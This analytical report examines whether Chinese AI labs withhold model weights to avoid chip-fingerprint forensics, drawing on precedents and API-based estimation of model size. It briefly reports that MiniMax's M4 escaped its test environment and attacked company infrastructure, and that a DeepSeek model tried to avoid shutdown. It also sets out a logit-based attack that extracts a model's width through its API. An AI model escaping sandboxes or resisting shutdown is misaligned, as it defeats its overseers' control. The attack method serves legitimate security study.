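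Even so, the policy would not help much if a company's main aim was to hide its chips. It could provide an excuse only for withholding models that match or beat the best open ones. DeepSeek's ordinary procedure lets it publish weak models, which show a fingerprint as clearly as strong ones do.

When Guancha checked DeepSeek's website on December 4, the document was gone, so Guancha relied on a copy that other users had saved. The reason for the removal is unclear. The policy may still be in effect, since the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as DeepSeek's on December 8. None of these accounts names a model that DeepSeek has withheld under the policy.

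### MiniMax's delay

MiniMax, one of the four companies whose models match Blackwell, launched its flagship M4 the same day DeepSeek published its policy. *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that MiniMax promised to publish the weights in a few weeks. *MiniMax M4*, a listing in the software directory TrustList, says the company first wants to complete its own and third-party safety evaluations. As of December 4, MiniMax had published only a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Users could access M4 through MiniMax's API, subscription plan and coding tool.

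MiniMax also removed or weakened some abilities in the general version of M4. The Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that, in MiniMax's tests, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks. It also found and patched serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. In addition, it combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defenses. MiniMax plans to offer the restricted abilities only to a limited group of approved research institutions in China.

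Some evidence from before the launch supports this account. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported on November 23 that an internal MiniMax model had helped find attacks on experimental cryptographic schemes. The company published its code, so other researchers can check those results, but they can't yet check the reported attacks on MiniMax's own systems. A company about to sell a model also has a commercial reason to talk about its dangerous abilities, because they make good advertising.

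M4's strength makes the safety explanation more plausible. In MiniMax's comparison, it beat every open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro won the other three. It was well behind the best closed models on some programming tests, scoring 44.0 against 73.3 on SWE-Marathon. According to the forum post, some comparisons were unequal; for example, two of the finance benchmarks used another MiniMax model as the judge. If M4 is also better at hacking than open-weight models but worse than the best closed ones, DeepSeek's policy would put it in L2, which calls for reducing the risks and releasing in phases. MiniMax says it is doing roughly that.

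The delay also benefits MiniMax commercially. Until it publishes the weights, no outside host can run M4 and undercut its price, so MiniMax keeps all the income from the weeks when interest in the model is highest. A gap between launch and release is not new. Months before the Blackwell report, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, though MiniMax plans to wait longer.

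MiniMax's promise to publish M4's weights suggests that it isn't trying to hide its chips. DePue had named the company three weeks earlier, so its leaders had every chance to learn what weights can reveal. They could have said nothing about publishing, and few people would have complained for a while. However, MiniMax could still cite a safety evaluation as a reason to delay the release further.

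M4's weights may also reveal less than those of MiniMax's previous flagship. MiniMax writes that it designed M4 to run efficiently on different chips, including Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip company T-Head. It says it pushed several chip platforms to their power limits during most stages of development, including the main training run. The company might have generated M4's starting values on any of these platforms. If it used a Chinese chip, investigators would presumably find no Nvidia fingerprint, and MiniMax would have no forensic reason to keep the weights private.

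Other Chinese companies have taken similar steps. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent announced plans to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights. Ma reports that Moonshot has new safety restrictions too. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that the companies were setting "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" rather than abandoning open source. That description seems fair so far. Weakening a model's hacking abilities still leaves its other weights open to inspection, so it does nothing to hide a chip.

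### Pressure from the Chinese government

The Chinese government could also decide for developers whether to release weights. Reuters reported on July 7, 2026, that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Cheung and Wang, who cite the report, add that officials raised the idea of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offense under the National Security Law. Such an offense might discourage employees from revealing how a company trained a model, but it would not affect evidence in weights the company had already published.

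Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that could turn such limits into a system. At a meeting convened in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control:

1. Developers would register basic, general-purpose technology with the authorities and could then publish it.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
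3. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed. Any release would be limited and tightly controlled.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers are forbidden to publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read strictly, the condition about vulnerabilities would probably cover M4, and perhaps every other strong programming model.

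These proposals are not law, but the idea has spread beyond universities. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the tiered approach to the general public. In a speech in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping had called for both openness and control, which left room for either approach.

Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego expects the danger of the models themselves to determine whether they are released. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected American organizations because of its hacking abilities. Witzke says in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that as Chinese models approach that level, China may also "find them to be too dangerous to be released", especially with open weights.

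A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that Beijing has less reason to worry because the most advanced models are so large that few people have the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China. The United States has that computing power, but it already has stronger models. This argument works better for threats from rival states than for crime, because a well-funded criminal group could rent the 20 or so H100 chips needed to hold Kimi K3.

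The government's actions have been milder than the proposals. Moonshot published K3's weights less than three weeks after Reuters reported the ministry's meetings. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it. Moonshot wasn't among the three companies reported to have attended, so K3's release is weak evidence of what officials told the others. But if the government had already decided to stop frontier releases, K3 would have been an obvious one to block.

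State pressure makes developers' motives harder to identify, because a company acting on official advice might give safety as its public reason. DeepSeek's policy somewhat resembles Chen's scheme. Both let developers publish weaker technology freely, require a review for mid-level technology and keep the strongest closed by default. DeepSeek may have adopted such rules partly to show officials that new legislation was unnecessary. Ma quotes Liu calling the companies' new restrictions "self-initiated", but a state newspaper would have little reason to publish any other account.

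### Testing for a hidden forensic motive

Fear of forensic exposure is not among the reasons reported for any of these decisions. The list is incomplete, however, and a developer or official may have mentioned it elsewhere. The American official who expected DeepSeek to remove signs of its chips raised a related point, but removing them would make it safer to publish weights, so it is not a reason to withhold them.

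Developers' failure to cite forensic scrutiny is weak evidence that it doesn't influence them, because a company that said it was withholding weights to hide which chips it used would be admitting that it had something to hide. It would cite safety instead, as would a company sincerely worried about safety. An observer can't distinguish the two companies by their statements but might be able to by their release decisions.

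If fear of exposure leads companies to withhold weights, those with restricted chips should do so sooner and more often than those without them. The available record follows.

| Developer | Nvidia chips indicated by its newest readable weights | Weights withheld, delayed or restricted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Hopper | Qwen 3 Max, closed | By January 2026 |
| ByteDance | Unknown for Doubao | Doubao models, closed | By August 2026 |
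| Moonshot | Blackwell | Kimi K3, delayed by 11 days | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Blackwell | No named model, but stricter conditions for the strongest | December 2026 |
| MiniMax | Blackwell | M4, delayed by a promised few weeks | December 2026 |

Evidence from before the Blackwell report of November 12 suggests that developers did not withhold weights to avoid forensic scrutiny. Alibaba held back its best model, although its newest readable weights match Hopper. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had more to hide, published models despite public accusations from American officials.

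This comparison can't be conclusive, as ByteDance's case shows. Investigators can identify a developer's chips from its weights only if it publishes the weights. If a company used restricted chips and kept its models closed for that reason, it would appear in the table as "unknown", even though it would be the most successful case of deterrence. Shipping records, rental contracts or former employees could reveal which chips it used.

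After November 12 the pattern looks a little more suspicious. The two companies that set new conditions or delays for publishing weights, DeepSeek and MiniMax, are both in the Blackwell group. Meanwhile Alibaba, in the Hopper group, open-sourced a small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a December 4 headline on TechNode, which also published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

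But two companies is a very small sample. A random pick of two from the nine developers that DePue matched to Nvidia chips would take both from the four in the Blackwell group one time in six (4/9 × 3/8). The pattern also weakens under a broader definition of caution. Counting every company reported to have new safety restrictions adds Moonshot from the Blackwell group and Alibaba and Tencent from the Hopper group, for a total of three out of four against two out of five. A split at least that lopsided toward Blackwell would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

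Even a much clearer difference between the groups would have an innocent explanation. Developers want Blackwell chips for training large, powerful models, which raise the most serious safety concerns. A company with the newest chips might therefore be more cautious even if nobody could detect that it had used them. Separating the two motives would require looking at models for which they conflict. A small, weak model whose training began on Blackwell chips poses little danger but still carries the fingerprint, so it would be hard to believe a developer that cited safety as its reason for withholding it. A powerful model whose training began on Huawei chips raises safety concerns but lacks that fingerprint, so a developer worried only about exposure would release it.

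The available decisions don't include a clear example of either. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash are comparatively small models with the Blackwell fingerprint, but their developers published them before the report. Their successors would be a better test than the next flagship. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that is weaker than the best open one in all four risk areas needs only the ordinary assessment, so the company would need another explanation for keeping such a model private.

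DeepSeek published the policy exactly three weeks after the Blackwell report, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report prompted it, because a lot else happened in those weeks. The US government restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centers, and Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to avoid being shut down. 刘 notes that OpenAI described on November 18 how it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a limit on how fast AI could improve itself, and his company postponed its next big training run from November to January. Neither company publishes the weights of its best models, so fear of weight forensics can't explain their caution, but their caution does show that safety worries were growing across the industry.

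Three weeks is also a short time to write a 12-page policy, choose reference models and set up a committee. DeepSeek could have done it that quickly, but it seems more likely that the work began earlier, perhaps after the ministry's meetings in July. A draft or internal message from before November 12 would settle what started the work, but it wouldn't show whether the report affected the final wording or publication date.

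A developer can also have several of these motives at once. A safety team may want a delay because a model can break into computers, a sales team may like having no competition for a month, and a lawyer may be relieved that nobody can examine the starting values yet. Fear of exposure would then affect the decision only if the developer would otherwise have gone ahead with the release.

M4 should give the first real indication, because anyone can look for a fingerprint once MiniMax publishes the weights. The most suspicious outcome would be if MiniMax kept M4 closed after it passed its safety evaluations, but continued to publish models of similar strength that began on Chinese chips.

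## Have firms or states held back before when disclosure produced evidence against them?

In the closest earlier cases, companies and governments mostly continued the useful activity and hid the evidence or denied what it showed. After authors sued Meta over the books in its training data, the company kept publishing its Llama weights but wrote less about where the data came from. The Soviet Union kept testing missiles but encrypted the test data. Meta did keep some Llama models out of the EU, but more to avoid regulators than investigators.

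### Meta's book data

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 with a paper, *LLaMA* (2023), that listed the sources of the training text and each one's share. Two collections of books, Project Gutenberg and Books3, together made up 4.5%. Project Gutenberg's books are in the public domain, but Books3, part of a public dataset called the Pile, includes many under copyright. Meta trained its larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 63 billion of them from books. The person who assembled Books3 has said that it holds 196,640 books, according to a legal complaint described by The Express Tribune.

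Listing Books3 in Meta's paper helped authors build a lawsuit. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* dates the case to July 7, 2023, and it eventually had thirteen plaintiffs, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz. Of the sources Meta listed for its early models, only Books3 contained the plaintiffs' works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta was free to leave Books3 out of its paper, and the plaintiffs would then have had much less evidence.

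Meta released Llama 2 eleven days after the authors sued. The model's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes the training text only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". For Llama 3, Meta gave percentages again, but by subject. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) lists them as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Those figures don't show whether Meta used a particular book. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) puts the training text for the later Llama 3.3 at about 15 trillion tokens and notes that Meta does not give the exact composition.

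| Model | Released | Training tokens | What Meta published about the data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | Up to 1.4 trillion | Named sources and their shares | Available to download |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 trillion | No breakdown | Available to download |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | About 15 trillion | Shares for four broad subjects | Available to download |

The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation. Eleven days is very little time to rethink a paper, and a list of data sources helps competitors as well as lawyers. OpenAI had already become vaguer about its data, even though it did not publish the weights of its main models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in security research, shows that OpenAI named the main sources for GPT-3 in 2020, but in 2023 described the sources for GPT-4 only as "licensed, created, and publicly-available".

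Meta's internal records are better evidence of motive because the lawsuit forced the company to hand them over. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen, an online library that offers books and articles for free regardless of copyright, to see whether its contents would be useful for training. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, but talks with publishers went badly. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on LibGen anyway.

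An internal Meta email quoted in The Verge's *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI* lists "mitigations" for using LibGen, including not saying publicly that any training data came from it. In another document, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), an employee warned that media coverage of pirated data could "undermine our negotiating position with regulators". Meta's staff therefore foresaw the evidence that disclosure would create, and the company chose to disclose less about its data. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) recounts that Meta debated in the summer of 2023 whether to release Llama 2 at all, but the company went ahead.

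Meta left LibGen out of its papers, but its use of the dataset became public in less than two years. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reported that authors suing Meta alleged Zuckerberg had approved the dataset and an employee had removed copyright information from it to hide infringement. The court later sided with Meta on the claim about copyright information.

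Meta kept releasing model weights, which were another source of evidence. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely several Llama models are to reproduce passages from books almost word for word. A high score suggests that a model saw the text in training only if the score is much higher than for a book the model can't have seen. The paper compares the results with those for a 2025 book, written after the models' training data ended. This control is imperfect because a new book can quote old ones.

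Meta also trained its models not to recite their training text. In the lawsuit, Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books, and the judge found that too little to matter. Like removing traces of a chip, this training reduces what outsiders can learn from a model while letting the developer keep the benefits of publishing it.

### What the copyright case says about weights

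Under American law, a copyright owner who wins a lawsuit can collect damages within a set range, generally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. If Meta had infringed every book in Books3 and all of them qualified for these damages, it would have owed between $147 million and $29.5 billion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled a similar lawsuit for $1.5 billion. That is about 0.3% of the $460 billion that Meta, at the low end of its forecast, expected to earn from generative AI over ten years.

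Meta has so far paid the thirteen authors nothing for training on their books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright, but only because these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments". The judge also wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other downloaders remained open, and in July 2026 the judge told the authors they would have to wait to appeal. By then major publishers and the novelist Scott Turow had sued both Meta and Zuckerberg (Batliner, 2026, *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta*).

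Meta kept publishing weights under a legal threat much more definite than anything a Chinese developer faces over a hardware fingerprint. That is some evidence against the deterrence claim, but it's limited because withholding the weights would have done little to protect Meta. The authors who sued objected to Meta copying their books, which it had done before any release. Authors also sued OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models were closed. Publishing the weights added little detection risk, while publishing a list of sources added a lot, and Meta cut the list.

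Meta also lost almost nothing by leaving out the details about books, since developers download Llama to use the model and few would reject it over a vague paper. A company with a fingerprint in its weights has a harder problem because the evidence is in the product itself. It can't remove that evidence by publishing less, although it may be able to overwrite the few rows of the embedding table where the pattern is clearest.

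Other companies have similarly cut what they disclose. Wan and colleagues score developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score roughly halved, falling by 29 points. The questions changed between the two editions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but some companies clearly stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

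Publishing a model's weights doesn't seem to make a company more open about how it trained the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points for transparency in 2025. Training compute and training data were among the subjects companies revealed least about, which gives investigators more reason to examine the weights.

EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that released the Pile, blames lawsuits for much of the secrecy about data. Its paper *The Common Pile v0.1* argues that lawsuits have "not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but have drastically reduced transparency. Researchers at some companies told the group that lawsuits were why they couldn't publish their work on data. EleutherAI has a stake in the argument because its own dataset included Books3, but its account fits Meta's behavior well, since the company kept using books but stopped naming them.

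### Keeping models out of the EU

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text, from customers in the EU. It planned to withhold later multimodal models too. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta's dispute was over the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, rather than the new AI Act. It concerned whether Meta could train models on what Europeans had posted on Facebook and Instagram.

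Disclosure had at least partly caused that dispute. In May, Meta announced that it would train on public posts, and it says it sent users in the EU more than 2 billion notifications explaining how to opt out. It had briefed regulators months earlier and, by its own account, heard little back. In June, after the public announcement, regulators ordered it to pause training on European data, and a couple of weeks later they sent it dozens of questions.

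As a result, Meta gave up only a little European business. That September, it released multimodal Llama 3.2 models under a license that denied usage rights to EU residents and EU-based companies. People elsewhere could still download them. Text-only versions remained available in Europe, and Meta had not trained those on EU users' data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans*.

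Meta's decision would not have hidden evidence, because a European official could have obtained the weights from almost anywhere. A license that excludes a region can reduce a company's legal exposure there, but it doesn't stop anyone from examining the file. The decision therefore shows that a company will hold back a model because of what a regulator may do, but it is little evidence of whether a company would do so because of what the weights contain.

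Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, where data protection law was nearly identical to the GDPR, because it saw less uncertainty about how regulators there would apply the law. Meta was responding to the behavior of a particular authority. Similarly, a Chinese developer might ignore a well-documented fingerprint while the US government did nothing about it, then stop publishing weights if the Commerce Department began adding companies to the Entity List on that evidence.

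Meta may also have withheld the weights because it expected the EU to give way under the pressure of losing a popular product. Apple had announced a month earlier that it would keep some AI features out of Europe. A company with this motive would presumably release the weights once it won a concession, which a company with something to hide could never do.

### The accusation against Huawei

The case most like the Blackwell finding came from China in 2025. On June 30, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that it said it had developed and trained on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, someone using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub and accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

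The two models have different shapes, with 72 billion and 14 billion parameters, so the analysis couldn't compare them weight by weight. It used a coarser measure based on the attention layers, which relate each word to the words around it. For each layer, it calculated how widely the attention weights were spread around their average. It then compared how closely the pattern of these values, from the first layer to the last, matched between the two models.

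*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's model and Qwen, far above the usual similarity between unrelated models. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The paper concludes that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to create the experts of a larger one and then training the result further.

That evidence is much weaker than a 100-sigma match over millions of weights. A profile has only one point per layer, so the comparison uses a few dozen numbers for each type of attention weight. Models with similar designs might also develop similar profiles without copying. To rule that out, an investigator would have to test many independently trained models that resemble Pangu and Qwen in depth and design.

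The analysis also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as Zhang (2025) reported. The notice shows that Huawei reused Qwen code, a common practice that Alibaba's license allows, but not that it reused Qwen's weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The anonymous accuser claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

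Checkpoints from the first days of training could have shown whether the model was derived from Qwen, because a model that started from random values does not resemble Qwen at that stage. Without them, the accusation is plausible but unproven.

Huawei continued to publish models, releasing more later in 2025 under the name openPangu, including one with 718 billion parameters. It had good reason to continue, since open models show potential customers that Ascend chips can train large systems. It also faced little legal risk, because Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under a license that allows others to build on it if they keep the required notices. Even a proven case would have been mainly an embarrassment, though a real one, because much of the computing behind the model would not have been done on Huawei's chips.

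The Pangu dispute is a fairly good precedent for hardware fingerprints as long as no authority acts on them. In both cases an outsider finds something embarrassing in the weights, and the company can deny it or keep quiet. The dispute is a poor precedent once governments impose penalties, because Huawei faced none over Pangu. Huawei was also already under American sanctions, which limits the further harm a new accusation could do.

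### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much more serious accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through "transfer stations", gray-market services that forward requests and hide who sent them.

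Some of the details are specific. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. The DeepSeek entry is less convincing because its dates conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out after the period they give.

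China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A government that publicly defends its companies makes it easier for them to carry on.

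At least two of the six have since published new weights. In November, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1-Pro, which may be an improved version of the model the agencies accused it of distilling from Claude. Alibaba released a small Qwen4 model in early December. MiniMax and DeepSeek have said they intend to publish more weights.

This is good evidence that an official accusation alone doesn't stop Chinese companies from publishing, but poor evidence about weight forensics, because most of the signs of distillation are in American companies' records. The agencies advise American companies to look for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, subscriptions used far more heavily than one person could manage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A Chinese company would leave these signs whether or not it published a model. Withholding weights would therefore have lost the accused companies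 customers and done very little to protect them.

The advisory imposed no penalty. Two months later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China grouped some of their recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", which suggests they thought the existing consequences were too weak. If Congress acts, the companies' next releases will be a better test of whether they hold back.

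### Missile telemetry

For states, the best-documented precedent is missile telemetry. Sensors on a test missile measure things such as acceleration, fuel use and stage separation. Because the flight usually destroys the missile, it broadcasts these measurements by radio for engineers to study. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used ships, aircraft and ground stations to record the broadcasts from each other's missiles.

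The recordings helped each side check the other's compliance with arms treaties. For example, an analyst can use data from the last stage of a missile's flight to estimate its throw-weight, which is the mass it can deliver, including its warheads and the mechanism that releases them. If the engine pushes with a force of 200,000 newtons and the missile's sensors record an acceleration of 50 meters per second squared, the remaining mass is 200,000 ÷ 50, or 4,000 kilograms. Subtracting the estimated mass of the engine, its casing and the remaining fuel leaves the throw-weight.

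The Soviet Union began encrypting some of the telemetry from its missile tests in the 1970s, while it was negotiating SALT II, a treaty with the United States to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers could still decode the data, so the Soviet Union lost nothing by encrypting it. American analysts could still track the missiles by radar but lost access to much of the data from their sensors.

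President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists contains several limits that telemetry would help to check. A submarine-launched missile could not have a greater throw-weight than the heaviest of the "light" land-based missiles. A missile on a test flight also could not make more warhead-releasing maneuvers than the number of warheads allowed for its type, even if it released nothing.

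Article XV forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification. In an added understanding on telemetry, the two sides agreed that each could transmit test data however it liked, including in encrypted form, except when denying the data "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

This compromise was hard to enforce. The country doing the encrypting decided which measurements the other side needed. If the Americans objected that a particular channel mattered, they risked revealing which Soviet broadcasts they could intercept and what they could learn from them. The treaty also never took legal effect. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and the Senate never approved it. Both governments still said they would broadly respect its limits.

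The Soviets continued to encrypt telemetry, and in 1986 President Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits, citing the encryption among several Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He also cited the SS-25 missile. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile, and Washington counted the SS-25 as a second. Moscow said it was an improved version of an old missile. The dispute depended partly on throw-weight, and full telemetry would have made it easier to settle.

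The punishment came seven years after the signing, after the treaty's original term had ended. No court had set its size, and the United States might have abandoned the limits anyway because of the other violations. A company can estimate what it could owe under copyright law much better than a government can predict how its rivals will react if it breaks a treaty. Those rivals may do nothing for years or resume an arms race.

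**A stricter rule changed how both sides handled test data.** START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required each side to broadcast all telemetry from its missile flight tests. It banned encryption, jamming and other ways of denying access, with narrow exceptions, so neither side had to argue about whether a particular encrypted channel impeded verification. After each test, the testing country also had to hand over tapes of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them. Both sides continued to test missiles while the rules applied, from December 1994 until the treaty expired in December 2009.

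New START, which took effect in 2011, required much less disclosure. The two countries exchanged telemetry on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year, and each chose which of its own launches to share. The treaty had no general ban on encrypting telemetry. It did not limit throw-weight, and inspectors could check the number of warheads on deployed missiles in person, so neither side needed telemetry to verify the main limits. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States stopped sharing telemetry that June, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

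These treaties show that rules can make a state reveal evidence it would prefer to hide, at least when its rival accepts the same duty. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state would stop publishing AI models. A government can't rely on a missile it has never tested, so the Soviet Union had to keep flying missiles even while the Americans were listening, but a developer can test a model in private and sell access to it through an API. If the Soviet Union could have tested its missiles indoors, it might well have done so, and the history of telemetry would then look like an example of withholding.

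Encryption also has no exact equivalent for open weights, because anyone who can run a published file can read the numbers in it. The closest substitute is removing the revealing rows before release, which would hide part of the evidence and keep nearly all the benefit of publishing. The Soviet example suggests that a developer would try this before it stopped publishing.

A reciprocal arrangement would also be harder to reach. Both superpowers tested missiles, so each could gain from the other's tapes. But Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, while the leading American companies keep their best models private. Requiring developers to leave evidence intact in published weights would therefore expose far more about China's AI development than about America's.

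## Would an API or a smaller distilled model avoid scrutiny?

Offering a model only through an API hides its starting values and exact size from the public, though outsiders can still test what the model can do and roughly estimate its size. Publishing a small distilled model hides almost everything about the large model it was distilled from, because the small model's weights come from a separate and far cheaper training run. Either option protects a developer fairly well against weight forensics but gives up some of the benefits of full release.

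### Capability, speed and price

Anyone with an account can test an API model. Epoch AI scores open and closed models on the same capability scale and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A developer therefore can't hide a suspicious jump in ability by keeping its weights private. But test scores are a poor guide to training compute, so a jump is little more than a reason to investigate.

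A model's speed and price give a rough idea of its size. To generate each token, the chips have to read all the model's active parameters from memory, so a model with fewer active parameters runs faster on the same hardware. Suppose a group of chips can read 20 trillion bytes per second. If the model has 200 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, the chips can generate at most 100 tokens per second for a single user. With 50 billion active parameters, the limit is 400.

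Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used price and speed to argue that OpenAI's GPT-4o was probably much smaller than the original GPT-4. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $10 and wrote 100 to 150 tokens per second, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

Such estimates depend on guesses about the provider, which may use faster chips than the analyst assumes, store the weights in fewer bits, or handle more users' requests at once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti) found that, among models of known size, larger ones tend to cost more, but a developer can charge whatever it likes. Speed is also weak evidence of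 an export-control breach, because it reflects the chips that run the model, which may not be the type that trained it.

### How output probabilities revealed a model's width

In March 2024, two groups independently showed that an API could leak details of a model's design by recovering the exact hidden dimension, or width, of OpenAI models. The papers were *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta.

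To pick a token, a language model's final layer takes a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. The 100,000 scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, whatever the prompt.

An outsider who can see the scores can find h in three steps:

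1. Send more than h different prompts and record the scores for each.
2. Put the scores in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction.
3. Count the singular values before they drop to almost nothing. That number is h.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and came within 1 of the true width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

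OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. A user could work through the whole vocabulary by pushing four new tokens into the top five with each request and comparing them with a fifth that stayed the same. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

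The costs were low, especially for the smaller models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues could estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's width for less than $1,000, and they published their figure of about 4,096.

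Width is only a loose guide to size. LLaMA 65B has about nine times as many parameters as LLaMA 7B but only twice the width (8,192 versus 4,096). A mixture-of-experts model can also gain experts without getting wider. Width also doesn't indicate the number of training tokens, so nobody could calculate training compute from it.

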